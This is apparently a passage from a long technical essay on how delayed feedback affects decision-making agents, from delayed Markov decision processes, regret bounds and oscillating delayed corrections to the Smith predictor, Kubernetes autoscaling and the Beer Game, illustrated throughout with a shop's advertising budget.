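Prompt rewards can also make up for late observations. If sales figures come in daily but the report on customers takes a week, the agent may infer from a drop in sales that customers have tired of the ads. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) rules this out by assuming that the reward arrives together with the state. Its model therefore cannot represent partial counts, such as the 20 of Monday's 50 sales that the shop's agent can see on Tuesday morning.

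### The augmented state

A Markov decision process is the standard model of decisions made step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The process has the Markov property, which means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

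For the shop, the state is how tired customers are of its ads, on a scale from 0 to 9. The agent chooses one of five budgets, from very low to very high, which change the level by −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 by the next morning. An agent that sees this morning's level can ignore how the level got there.

In a delayed Markov decision process, the agent at time t sees only the state from k steps earlier, s(t−k). An early technical note, *Markov Decision Processes with State-Information Lag*, analyzed a one-step lag. In the shop k is 7, so each morning the agent learns what the level was a week ago. If it reads a 4, customers are now fresh if it has spent very little since then, but sick of the ads if it has spent heavily. The agent should choose different budgets in these two cases. Tomorrow's reading also depends on the budget from a week ago, which today's reading doesn't include, so the readings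 alone lack the Markov property.

The solution is to add the missing actions. The augmented state is the last observed state together with every action taken since:

x(t) = [s(t−k), a(t−k), a(t−k+1), …, a(t−1)]

The next morning, the observed state moves forward by one day to s(t−k+1). Its probabilities depend on s(t−k) and a(t−k), which are both in x(t). The list of actions drops its oldest entry and gains today's action. So x(t) and today's action determine the probabilities for x(t+1), which restores the Markov property. The augmented state x(t) also determines the belief, which is the probability of each possible present state. The expected reward is the average reward over that belief.

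Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht proved that, for both constant and random delays, adding the agent's recent actions to the last observed state turns the delayed problem into an ordinary one that differs only in the number of states. An agent can therefore use any standard method, and the best policy for the augmented problem is also the best for the delayed one. To do this, the agent has to log its recent actions.

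The augmented state can't replace information that has yet to arrive. If a competitor started a sale on Friday, neither last Tuesday's level nor the list of budgets reflects it. Even the best policy under delay may therefore earn much less than the best policy without delay.

Adding the actions still awaiting feedback to the state also makes the problem much larger. With five possible actions, one action a day and a lag of seven days, each original state becomes 5^7 = 78,125 augmented states.

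| Lag | Possible action histories | Time to try each one once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 5 days |
| 3 days | 125 | 4 months |
| 7 days | 78,125 | 214 years |
| 14 days | 6.1 billion | 17 million years |

The shop's ten levels become 781,250 augmented states. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) show that the computation for policy iteration, a standard planning method, also grows exponentially with the lag. Many of these histories have much the same effect, and a practical agent has to exploit that.

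### Predicting the present state

A belief model predicts the present state from the last observed state and the actions taken since, and the agent acts as if it had observed the predicted state. For example, if the level was 4 a week ago and the budgets since have changed it by +1, +1, 0, −1, 0, +1 and 0, the agent acts as if it had observed a 6. The agent again needs only ten states, but it also needs a good model of how budgets affect customers.

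Each predicted day builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. If the model is right about the next day 95% of the time, it has a 70% chance of getting 7 days in a row right and a 44% chance of getting 16 right.

In *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a belief model and a policy entirely on recordings from systems without delay, then tested them with lags of 4, 8 and 16 steps. The belief model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), predicts the whole sequence of missing states. A shop could train in a similar way on its old records, because they are complete and it can put them in order.

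In a small maze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal, the method scored 83, 77 and 40 at the three lags, while a standard method trained on augmented states scored 72, 44 and 13. When the lag varied randomly between 1 and 16 steps, the belief method scored 67 instead of 40, since most observations were fresher. Training the belief model and the policy together also helped, raising the score for a hopping robot with a lag of 16 steps from 68 to 99.

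The method had clear failures. In the large maze it never scored above 2, but the other methods did no better, so the lag can't be the only reason. With medium-quality recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, its score fell from 47 to 6 as the lag rose from 4 to 16.

### Merging equivalent augmented states

Raising the level by one on Monday and lowering it by one on Tuesday usually leaves the shop's agent where the reverse order would, so it has no reason to learn separate policies for the two histories. Lee and colleagues (2026) merge augmented states that lead to the same belief about the present. When nothing is random, the merged states never outnumber the original ones, so the shop's 781,250 augmented states shrink to at most ten. The researchers prove that the best policy is still the best after merging, and that Q-learning, a standard learning method, needs about as much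 experience as it would without delay.

Stock managers have long used a version of this idea. If customers will wait for sold-out goods, a manager deciding how much to order can add the units on order to those on the shelf and ignore when each order was placed.

Finding equivalent states from data is resource-intensive, so the researchers tested a shortcut. If the environment has no randomness, merging equivalent states gives the original problem without delay. Once the late observations arrive, their program reconstructs what happened at each step and trains an undelayed policy on it. It then trains the delayed policy to match the undelayed one. The table gives average scores for HalfCheetah, where the standard algorithm SAC scores 8,608 without delay.

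| Method | Lag 5 | Lag 10 | Lag 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring the lag | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| SAC on augmented states | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| SAC with step-by-step prediction of the present | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| BPQL (augmented states to choose actions, original states to evaluate them) | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| BPQL plus the merging shortcut | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

Much of the improvement over plain augmentation comes from BPQL, an earlier method. Merging adds almost nothing at a lag of 5 but a lot at 20. The combination of BPQL and merging had the highest score on all six tasks at a lag of 20, but another earlier method beat it on two of them at shorter lags. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the combination scored only 1,152 at a lag of 20, compared with 3,306 for SAC without delay.

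The exact result requires a deterministic environment and a constant lag. When the researchers added random errors to the robots' movements, with a standard deviation of 10% of the largest possible action, scores at a lag of 10 fell to between 65% and 84% of their earlier values. For processes with more randomness, the theory allows the agent to merge states whose beliefs are similar but not identical, and bounds the resulting loss in performance.

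These experiments also differ greatly from daily business decisions. HalfCheetah acts every 0.05 seconds, so a lag of 20 steps is one second. Each program trained for a million steps, which would take the shop's agent more than 2,700 years at one decision a day. A shop could borrow the idea of merging, but it would have to get most of its knowledge of customers from sources other than trial and error.

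### When the lag varies

If some of the shop's reports arrive after a day and others after a week, the augmented state will have a different length each morning. Lee and colleagues' conservative agent avoids this by holding every observation until the longest possible lag has passed. If reports take one to seven days, the agent uses each one on the seventh day, so any method for a fixed lag of seven days will work.

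The researchers combined this rule with BPQL and tested it on six robot tasks with random lags of up to 5, 10 and 20 steps. On a scale where random behavior scores 0 and SAC without delay scores 1, the combination averaged 0.91 for lags of up to 5 and 0.81 for lags of up to 10. The best competing methods scored 0.28 and 0.34 lower, respectively. As expected, the combination's scores were in most cases close to those of BPQL with a fixed lag equal to the maximum.

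The rule throws away fresh information, which can hurt performance. With lags of up to 20 steps, an agent following it scored 567 at balancing a pendulum, while one that predicted the present from the latest usable observation scored 934. The conservative agent must also know the maximum lag. If nearly all reports arrive within a week but a few take 30 days, it runs the shop on month-old information.

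An agent that uses observations as they arrive has to handle those that arrive out of order. If each observation describes the complete state, the agent can use the newest and ignore older ones that arrive later. If each covers only part of the state, the agent needs them all. For example, if an agent works out its stock from delivery notes and Wednesday's note arrives before Tuesday's, it still needs Tuesday's note, because both deliveries are on the shelf.

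*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for observations that arrive after random delays. The filter stores each observation with its date and keeps an estimate of the state up to the first missing observation. From there it works forward day by day, using the observation if it has arrived and a prediction if it hasn't. If Tuesday's observation arrives on Friday, the filter goes back to Tuesday and recalculates everything since.

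DA-Dreamer adds the filter to Dreamer, a program that learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model. In one test, a simulated robot arm had 50 steps to finish a task using camera images that arrived about 20 steps late. DA-Dreamer succeeded at pressing a button behind a wall 91% of the time, compared with 12% for an agent that treated the latest image as current. For sliding a plate, the rates were 45% and 5%. Closing a drawer was so easy that both agents nearly always succeeded. Another agent, which paused until a new image arrived, never succeeded at two of the four tasks and almost never at a third, even with lags of at most five steps.

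DA-Dreamer can benefit from fresher data. After training with lags of 0 to 20 steps, it did much better when tested with lags of 0 to 10 and stayed stable with lags of 10 to 20. On HalfCheetah with lags of up to 20, however, it scored 2,959, lower than the 4,243 scored by an earlier method. Its prediction errors accumulate, as in other belief models, and the amount of recalculation grows in proportion to the maximum lag.

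Sometimes the agent can influence when it gets an observation, for example by paying for a customer survey. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, model this with the same augmented state, except that the list of actions grows until the next observation and then resets to empty. The agent has to weigh an action's reward against its chance of revealing the state.

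### How much regret a lag adds

The robot experiments measure performance on particular tasks. Theorists instead study an agent's worst-case regret, which is how much less it earns in total than it would have by always making the best single choice in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, n, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the cost of a lag depends on whether the world stays the same. In a stochastic bandit problem, each option has a fixed average reward. Say ad A brings 50 sales a day and ad B brings 40. The agent runs an ordinary bandit algorithm and keeps a queue of results for each ad. When the algorithm picks ad B, the agent gives it a result from B's queue and asks for the next choice. If the queue is empty, the agent shows ad B to customers until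 a result for it arrives. Any day with ad B is as informative as any other, so the algorithm learns just as it would without a lag. The extra loss comes from showing the worse ad while waiting:

regret with lag ≤ regret without lag + Σ (option's shortfall × most results outstanding for it)

At most seven results are outstanding in the shop, and ad B falls short by ten sales a day, so the lag adds at most 70 lost sales. This limit is the same for one year as for ten. If there is no maximum lag but the average is finite, the added loss can grow slowly with time. *Optimism And Delays In Episodic Reinforcement Learning* finds a similar added term for agents that repeat a task of fixed length, which depends on the expected delay, the length of the task, and the numbers of states and actions.

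In the adversarial setting, rewards can change in any way from one round to the next, so last week's results may be no guide to today. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of an algorithm in turn. The shop's agent would need eight, each acting every eighth day, so that each copy has its last result before it acts again. But each copy learns from only an eighth of the days. If regret without a lag grows like √n, the eight copies together have a regret of

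8 × √(n/8) = √(8n)

or 2.8 times as much. The total delay D over n days is 7n, so √(8n) is the same as √(n + D). The total delay enters under a square root, but its cost keeps growing with time.

*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) extends work on delayed feedback to Markov decision processes with changing costs. Over K episodes, each a fresh run of the same task, its algorithms' regret grows like √(K + D), where D is the total delay, if the agent eventually learns what every action would have cost. If the agent learns only the costs of its own actions, the general bound is worse, at (K + D)^(2/3).

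Later algorithms brought this harder case down to a square root of K and D as well, but the main term of their regret grew in proportion to the number of states. In November 2026, Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, reduced this to the square root of the number of states, which is the best possible. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, their regret is of the order

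H^(5/2) × √(SAK) + H³ × √D

up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on how this grows with S, A, K or D, though the dependence on H may still be too high.

They achieved this by adding delays on purpose. To evaluate a policy, their algorithm must estimate how often that policy leads to each state. Past episodes used other policies, and repeating the same policy just to collect data would slow down learning. The algorithm therefore evaluates each policy using later episodes, while continuing to update the policy it acts on. It accepts or rejects those episodes at random, with probabilities chosen so that the accepted ones are distributed as if the old policy had produced them. This delay in evaluation doesn't increase the order of the regret.

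For a shop, such bounds are mostly of theoretical interest. If episodes last a week, results arrive a week late, and the agent loses at most 1 a day, the delay term H³√D is about 2,470 after a year, even without its constants and logarithms. The agent can lose at most 364 in that year, and the term doesn't fall below the largest possible loss until after 46 years.

The bounds also assume labeled feedback. In the model of Joulani and colleagues, each result is labeled with the time of the decision that led to it. Kulkarni and colleagues delay only the losses, each of which is linked to its episode, and the agent sees immediately which states it visited. If rewards were unlabeled, the agent would first have to separate the effects of its actions, for instance by repeating each action many times in a row.

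Regret also depends on which policy the agent is compared with. Ryabchenko and Mou's algorithm has regret of the same order as the known rate for an agent that always sees the state, but they measure that regret against the best policy with the same gaps in its observations. It therefore doesn't include the reward that both the algorithm and that policy lose because of those gaps.

Finally, a loss that doesn't grow with time can still ruin a business. Suppose a pricing error costs a shop $5,000 a day, and the shop has $20,000 in the bank. An agent that waits seven days for the first result would lose $35,000. That is negligible when averaged over enough years, but the shop runs out of money after four days. The bandit bounds hold under the assumption that the agent can always play another round and that today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's rewards. But customers who leave because of a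 price may never return, and an agent that repeats a correction before seeing its effect can turn a small error into a large one.

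## Why correcting on old information causes oscillation

Suppose someone finds their shower too cold. They turn the knob toward hot, but the warmer water takes ten seconds to reach them. After five seconds the water is still cold, so they turn the knob again. Once both turns take effect, the water is scalding. They turn the knob back, but the water stays hot for another ten seconds, so they keep turning and go too far.

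This person judges the temperature correctly every time but mistakenly attributes it to the current knob setting, when it results from the setting ten seconds ago. An agent that sets a budget from last week's sales can make the same mistake, even if its data are complete and free of noise.

### The delayed correction equation

Let x(n) be the gap between the target and the result on day n, q the gain, and k the lag in days. Each morning the agent corrects a share q of the latest gap it can read in full:

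x(n+1) = x(n) − q × x(n−k)

With k = 0, the agent reads yesterday's final count this morning. The shop's agent has to wait a week longer, so its k is 7.

A one-day lag is easier to follow by hand. Suppose a competitor opens on Monday and takes ten sales a day from the shop, an extra sale still costs $20 in advertising, and nothing varies by chance. The target is 50 sales and the gain is 1.

| Morning | Latest complete count | Change to the budget | New budget | Sales that day |
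|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50 (Saturday) | none | $1,000 | 40 |
| Tuesday | 50 (Sunday) | none | $1,000 | 40 |
| Wednesday | 40 (Monday) | +$200 | $1,200 | 50 |
| Thursday | 40 (Tuesday) | +$200 | $1,400 | 60 |
| Friday | 50 (Wednesday) | none | $1,400 | 60 |
| Saturday | 60 (Thursday) | −$200 | $1,200 | 50 |
| Sunday | 60 (Friday) | −$200 | $1,000 | 40 |
| Monday | 50 (Saturday) | none | $1,000 | 40 |

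Wednesday's increase closes the gap. On Thursday morning the agent reads Tuesday's count, which predates the increase, and adds another $200 for a gap that no longer exists. The second Monday has the same budget and sales as the first, and the cycle repeats every six days.

With a seven-day lag, the same rule performs much worse. The agent adds $200 on eight mornings in a row before it sees the effect of the first increase. By then the budget is $2,600 and the shop is making 120 sales a day. The agent then cuts the budget by a larger amount each morning, and within a week the rule gives a budget below zero.

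### How large a correction is safe

Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, a paper in theoretical population biology, worked out when the gap dies out. The gain has to satisfy

0 < q < 2 cos(kπ / (2k + 1))

*The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) extends the result to pairs of linked quantities and proves that once the gain passes the limit, raising it further never makes the loop stable again.

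A gap that eventually dies out can still overshoot several times on the way. To find the gains that avoid this, suppose the gap shrinks by the same ratio L every day, so that x(n) is proportional to L^n. Putting this into the equation and dividing by L^(n−k) gives

q = L^k × (1 − L)

For the gap to shrink without changing sign, L must lie between 0 and 1. In that range, L^k(1 − L) has a maximum, where its derivative kL^(k−1) − (k+1)L^k is zero. This happens at L = k/(k+1), so the largest possible gain is

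q = k^k / (k + 1)^(k+1)

If the gain is any higher, no such L exists, and the gap keeps crossing zero. *On oscillation of difference equations with continuous time and variable delays* (Braverman and Johnson, 2019) cites proofs of both directions of this result for a fixed lag. With a one-day lag, the limit is 1/4 and L is 1/2, which matches a worked example in *Iterative oscillation tests for difference equations with several non-monotone arguments* (Braverman, Chatzarakis and Stavroulakis, 2016). At that gain, a sudden gap of ten sales would go 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9 and so on toward zero.

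| Lag | The gap dies out if the gain is below | It does so without overshooting if the gain is at most | Cycle length at the stability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 2 | 1 | 2 days |
| 1 day | 1 | 0.25 | 6 days |
| 3 days | 0.445 | 0.105 | 14 days |
| 7 days | 0.209 | 0.049 | 30 days |
| 14 days | 0.108 | 0.025 | 58 days |

For a lag of k days, where k is at least three, the highest stable gain is close to 1.57 / (k + ½), so doubling the lag roughly halves it. The highest gain that avoids overshoot is about a quarter as large.

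A gain of about 0.1 was sensible when the shop got its counts the next morning. With a seven-day lag, that gain is still stable, but sales now overshoot the target. After the competitor opens, sales pass the target on day 18 and are 2.5 above it by day 25.

### A cycle that looks like a trend

At the stability limit, the gap oscillates indefinitely in a smooth wave. The wave's slope at any moment is opposite in sign to its height a quarter of a cycle earlier. In the delayed loop, the change from day n to day n+1 is opposite in sign to the gap on day n−k. That change is centered half a day after day n, so a quarter cycle lasts k + ½ days and a full cycle lasts 4k + 2 days.

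In the shop, a seven-day lag produces a 30-day cycle. Sales rise for about two weeks and then fall for about two weeks, which looks like a market change or the effect of monthly paydays. Nothing in the business takes 30 days, so the agent is unlikely to suspect its own seven-day delay. If it blames each fall on weak demand and raises the budget, it keeps the cycle going.

Below the limit, the swings fade, but this can take months. With a gain of 0.2, each cycle is only about a tenth smaller than the last. Every unusually good or bad day also starts a new swing, so a real shop would see irregular swings that never fully stop.

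The agent can test whether it is causing the swing by holding the budget constant for a month. The swing will stop if it comes from the agent's own corrections and continue if it comes from the market. But the agent can't respond to real changes during that month. It can also look at the sales each extra dollar brings. If that figure stays steady while budget and sales rise and fall together, the budget is probably driving the swing.

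### How lag amplifies noise

Without a lag, an agent that corrects on noisy counts multiplies the variance of daily sales by 2 / (2 − q), as in the funnel experiment. A lag keeps a mistaken correction in place longer because the agent has to wait to see its effect before it can undo it.

With a one-day lag, the same calculation gives

1 + q(1 + q) / ((1 − q)(2 + q))

At a gain of 0.9, the variance of the shop's daily sales is 1.8 times the noise variance with no lag and 6.9 times with a one-day lag. The standard deviation would be about 9.5 with no lag and 18 with the lag, compared with 7 if the agent did nothing. As the gain approaches 1, the variance with the one-day lag grows without limit.

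Small gains add much less variance. At a gain of 0.1, the corrections increase it by 5% with no lag, 6% with a one-day lag and 12% with a seven-day lag.

### Correcting less, or less often

The simplest remedy is a lower gain, but this makes the agent slower to fix real problems. With a seven-day lag, the highest gain that avoids overshooting is 0.049. At that gain, the shop needs 18 days to close half the gap that the competitor opened and 34 days to close nine tenths of it. Both figures include the eight days before the agent reads the first bad count.

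A similar trade-off between lag and gain appears when training language models. To save time, some systems let one copy of a model generate answers while another copy learns from them, and update the generating copy only occasionally. The learning copy therefore trains on answers from an older version of itself. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the number of learning steps between these updates and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In tests on two small Llama models, the largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps between updates.

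A lower learning rate did not always prevent collapse, though. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps before the collapse, so a run could improve for a long time and still be unstable. Song and colleagues attribute the collapses to old data reinforcing the direction in which the model is already drifting, which is a different mechanism from the shop's. Although the scaling is similar, the delayed correction equation does not describe these collapses.

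The agent could instead make larger corrections and wait for each to take effect. If the shop's agent acts every eighth morning, it has one complete day of results under the current budget before it changes the budget again. Without noise, even a gain of 1 is then safe, and the first correction closes the whole gap.

Waiting has two drawbacks. If a new problem begins just after the agent has acted, the agent takes up to 15 days to respond instead of eight. The agent also has only one complete day of data under the current budget, so at a gain of 1 it still doubles the variance from one correction to the next. Waiting another week would let it average eight days of data, which would reduce the standard deviation of the reading from about 7 sales to 2.5.

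Small daily corrections and large occasional ones can close a gap in about the same time. If the shop's agent corrects half the gap every eighth day, the shortfall drops below one sale on day 32, compared with day 34 if it corrects daily at a gain of 0.049.

In *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates*, Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro (2018) found something similar for gradient descent, a standard way to train models by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce an error. When information about the error arrives late, the method follows the delayed correction equation. Without noise, its guarantee is no better than if it waited out the lag after each step before taking the next. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the lag, and no standard gradient method can avoid this.

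When feedback is also noisy, after enough rounds with a well-chosen step size, the noise causes nearly all of the remaining error and the effect of the delay is negligible. This result assumes a fixed goal that the program can keep getting closer to. A shop whose market keeps changing never reaches that stage, so the delay keeps adding to its error.

### Counting corrections still in progress

The person in the shower could also remember how far they have already turned the knob. If they know that one turn will make the water warm enough, they can make that turn and wait, even though the water is still cold.

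The shop's agent can do this by subtracting the expected effect of its recent corrections from the gap it reads:

estimated gap now = latest complete gap − expected effect of corrections made since that day

On Tuesday of the second week, the agent reads the first bad count, 40 sales, and adds $200. On Wednesday it reads 40 again. The complete records don't yet reflect the $200, so the agent counts the ten sales that the money should bring, estimates that the gap is zero, and leaves the budget alone. A gain of 1 no longer causes overshoot, and the agent can still respond every morning to anything new in the data.

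This is the idea behind the Smith predictor, a control method from 1957. MathWorks, a maker of engineering software, also explains it with a shower. The controller uses a model to predict the temperature a knob setting will eventually produce, and chooses the setting based on that prediction. It also compares the actual temperature with the model's delay-adjusted prediction for that moment, and uses any difference to correct for outside disturbances. *Control of dead-time process*, a review of such methods, describes the Smith predictor as the most widely used way to compensate for a delay in systems with one input and one output.

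The augmented state contains the observation and actions that the agent needs for this. The agent also has to estimate what those actions will do, and a wrong estimate can bring the oscillation back.

Suppose an extra sale costs $10, but the agent still believes it costs $20. Its first $200 brings 20 sales instead of ten, raising the total from 40 to 60. The agent assumes it has closed the gap and does nothing for eight days. Then it reads the first count of 60 and cuts $200, and sales fall back to 40. This 16-day cycle repeats forever. If extra sales are even cheaper, each swing is larger than the last. The opposite error is less dangerous. If an extra sale costs $40, each correction closes half of the remaining gap, so the agent reaches its target slowly.

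Misjudging the length of the lag can be just as damaging. If the agent subtracts only its last three corrections instead of all seven, it stops accounting for the $200 after three days and adds it again. With the right price per sale and a gain of 1, sales then swing between 40 and 60 in a 24-day cycle that never fades.

Some systems tolerate much less error than the shop. Hajdu and Insperger (2014), in *Demonstration of the sensitivity of the Smith predictor to parameter uncertainties*, studied a system that oscillates without friction, like an ideal weight on a spring. Overestimating one of its parameters even slightly could make the controlled system unstable, although a slight underestimate did not. With a little friction, the controller tolerated small errors, but the range of safe settings shrank sharply as the overestimate grew from 10% to 12%.

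Adjusting for old information may also not help. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* (2026) tested a correction that adjusts late training signals for how much the language model has changed since. The correction was too small to matter at ordinary strength and made training worse at higher strength.

### Dead bands and cooldowns

An agent that can't predict the effects of its actions can still use simpler rules, such as a dead band, which is a range around the target in which the agent does nothing. A dead band prevents many small, unnecessary corrections, but it also leaves small real problems uncorrected. Outside the band, the agent corrects as it did before, so a large gap can still cause it to overshoot.

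The width of the band has to suit the noise. If the shop's agent ignores gaps of up to five sales, or 10%, chance alone will take the count outside the band on more than 40% of days. If it ignores gaps of up to 14 sales, that drops to about 4% of days, but the agent will usually ignore a lasting fall of 20% too. The agent would do better to apply a narrow band to the average of several days' sales.

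A cooldown is a minimum time between corrections. An agent with a cooldown, unlike one on a fixed schedule, can respond on any morning if it hasn't made a correction recently. The drawback is that it can't correct a new problem that arises during the cooldown until the cooldown ends.

The cooldown also has to be long enough for the agent to see the effect of its last correction. Suppose the shop's agent waits three days between changes, with a gain of 1 and a seven-day lag. It adds $200 on days 8, 11 and 14, before it sees the first count that reflects a larger budget. That is better than eight increases in a row, but the total is still three times what the shop needs. With an eight-day cooldown, the agent adds $200 only once.

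### How Kubernetes avoids flapping

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software on groups of computers. It can run an application as several identical copies, called pods, and its autoscaler adds or removes pods as demand changes. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the autoscaler checks the load every 15 seconds by default and calculates

new number of pods = current number × current load per pod / target load per pod

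rounded up. If ten pods are running at 90% of their requested processor capacity and the target is 60%, it asks for 15. This is a gain of 1, because one correction is meant to close the whole gap.

New pods take time to start, so the ten old pods may still be running at 90% at the next check. An autoscaler that ignored this delay would multiply 15 by 1.5 and request 23 pods. Kubernetes treats the five new pods as using no capacity, which gives an average of 60% across all 15, so it requests no more. Like the Smith predictor, it accounts for a correction that has not yet taken effect.

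The load also rises and falls on its own, which can lead an autoscaler to add and remove pods repeatedly, a problem engineers call flapping. By default, Kubernetes has a dead band of 10% and a five-minute "stabilization window" for removing pods. The autoscaler reduces the pods only to the highest pod count it has calculated during that window.

Kubernetes' *Configurable scale up/down velocity for HPA* (2019), the proposal that made these settings adjustable, includes an example with ten pods, one check a minute and a ten-minute window. The calculated pod counts in the window are 10, 9, 8, 9, 9, 8, 9, 8, 9 and 8. The highest is 10, so the autoscaler keeps all ten pods. A minute later, the 10 drops out of the window and a 7 comes in. The highest count is now 9, so the autoscaler removes one pod. It would have removed three if it had used only the latest count.

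By default, the autoscaler has no such window for adding pods. The proposal explains that an application handling critical web traffic should grow as fast as possible, even in response to a false alarm, and shrink slowly in case traffic rises again. Unlike a cooldown, the scale-down window lets the autoscaler add pods at any time, but it leaves some capacity idle. Huawei Cloud's *HPA Scale-in Stabilization Window* warns that a window that is too short causes pods to be repeatedly created and deleted, while one that is too long means paying for pods that are no longer needed.

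The shop's agent could use a similar rule and cut the budget only to the highest level it has calculated in the past eight mornings. This would prevent a cut after one bad day, but an agent that mistakes late sales for lost ones would still cut a healthy budget, though more slowly.

### Limits of the equation

The equation assumes a constant lag, and the safe range can be smaller if the lag varies. Stavroulakis and Braverman (2020), in *Stability and oscillation of linear delay differential equations*, studied the version of the loop with continuous corrections. If the lag stays nearly constant, the loop is stable when lag times gain is below π/2, or about 1.57. If the lag varies up to a known maximum, the product has to be below 1.5 to guarantee stability. That limit is only about 5% lower, but an agent close to it could become unstable if some of its reports started arriving irregularly.

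The limit for avoiding overshoot is less reliable when the lag varies. Braverman and Johnson give an example, also in continuous time, with a gain of 1/4 and a lag of at most one day. If the lag were always one day, the gap would shrink steadily to zero, but in their example the lag is sometimes shorter and the gap changes sign within seven days. Fresher information can make things worse here because some corrections respond to the gap at a different time of day, when it is larger. They also construct varying lags that avoid oscillation however high the gain is, so a single formula can't cover every pattern of delays.

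The shop's real data don't have a single lag either, because each day's sales figures arrive gradually. An agent that scales up the early counts can respond sooner than the equation allows, but it then acts on less certain figures.

The equation also assumes that each extra dollar has the same effect at any budget. In practice, the first few hundred dollars of advertising may bring in many more sales per dollar than the last few hundred. The agent's effective gain is then higher when the budget is low, so a loop that is stable at $1,000 a day may oscillate at $300. The budget also can't fall below zero or exceed what the shop can pay, so an unstable loop swings between these limits, whereas in the equation its swings grow forever.

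Finally, the equation describes one agent whose swings affect nobody else. But when a shop's orders to its supplier rise and fall, the supplier sees demand swing too, and may respond with delayed corrections of its own.

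## Overreaction in the Beer Game, by people and by language models

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from MIT, about sixty years old, in which four people run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. The retailer sells beer to customers, and each of the other stages supplies the one before it. This puts four delayed feedback loops in a row, so that one player's corrections become the next player's demand.

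Every week, each player ships what the stage below has ordered. The player's only decision is how many cases to order from the stage above, or, for the factory, from its own brewery. Only the retailer sees customer demand. The other players see only the orders they receive, and players may not talk to each other. Beer arrives three or four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to the stage below costs $1 a week. The team tries to minimize the total cost of all four stages.

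### What Sterman's players did

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) reports the best-known experiment with the game. The final version appeared in a journal in 1989. Sterman had records from 48 games played by MIT students and business executives. Many contained bookkeeping errors, so he kept only 11 games, with 44 players.

Each stage began with 12 cases in stock. Customers wanted four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, and this increase was the only outside disturbance to the chain. The players expected to play 50 weeks, but Sterman stopped the game after about 36 so that nobody would change strategy as the end approached.

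Customer demand rose once, by four cases, but the factory's orders rose from 4 cases to an average peak of 32. Players ran out of beer and ordered more and more as their backlogs grew to an average peak of 35 cases. When the beer arrived, they cut their orders, but their stocks still climbed to an average peak of 40 cases. One full swing took about 21 weeks. Retailers' orders peaked in week 16 and factories' in week 20, and the variance of factory orders was on average 5.5 times that of retail orders. The bullwhip effect is this increase in order swings at each stage further from the customer.

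Sterman also had a computer play by a simple rule, using only the information a player would have. He searched for the settings that gave the rule its lowest cost. The human teams' average cost was ten times higher.

He then fitted the same rule to each player's orders, to find out what the players were doing differently:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

Here α is the player's gain, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. An order can't be negative. On average, the fitted rule explained 71% of the variance in a player's orders, so it describes their behavior fairly well.

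In the benchmark rule, both α and β were 1. As with the Smith predictor, a gain of 1 is safe because the rule counts everything already on its way. But the average player's β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of their outstanding orders.

Suppose a player expects to sell eight cases a week and waits four weeks for deliveries. The player wants 12 cases on the shelf and 32 on the way, but has 4 on the shelf and 40 on the way. The shelf is eight cases short, and the eight extra cases on order will make up the shortfall. A player with a gain of 1 and a β of 1 therefore orders eight cases, which matches demand. If β is 0.34 instead, the player counts only about three of the extra cases and orders 13. The missing beer still hasn't arrived the next week, so the player orders too much again.

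Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, until the first one comes. Most of his players blamed events outside their control for the swings, although customer demand was constant after week five.

Companies can also cause the bullwhip effect without making such mistakes, by ordering in full truckloads, stocking up during a price cut, or asking for more than they need when a supplier is rationing. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed the usual operational causes from the game and told every player the probability of each level of customer demand. Orders still varied more at each stage up the chain.

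It is harder to say from such experiments how much worse people do as the delay grows. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, asked people to keep a stock on target while their own actions also affected the outside disturbance. He varied the strength and delay of this side effect. People performed worse when it was stronger, but he could not show that the length of the delay mattered. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, returned to the question, and many experiments have found that delay hurts performance. However, the delay in Diehl's experiment applied to a side effect, whereas a player in the Beer Game waits for the main effect of every order.

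### Language models against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. Each week, each model received its stage's stock, backlog, incoming order, last order, last delivery and costs, and returned the number of cases to order. They compared the results with games played by more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 cohorts.

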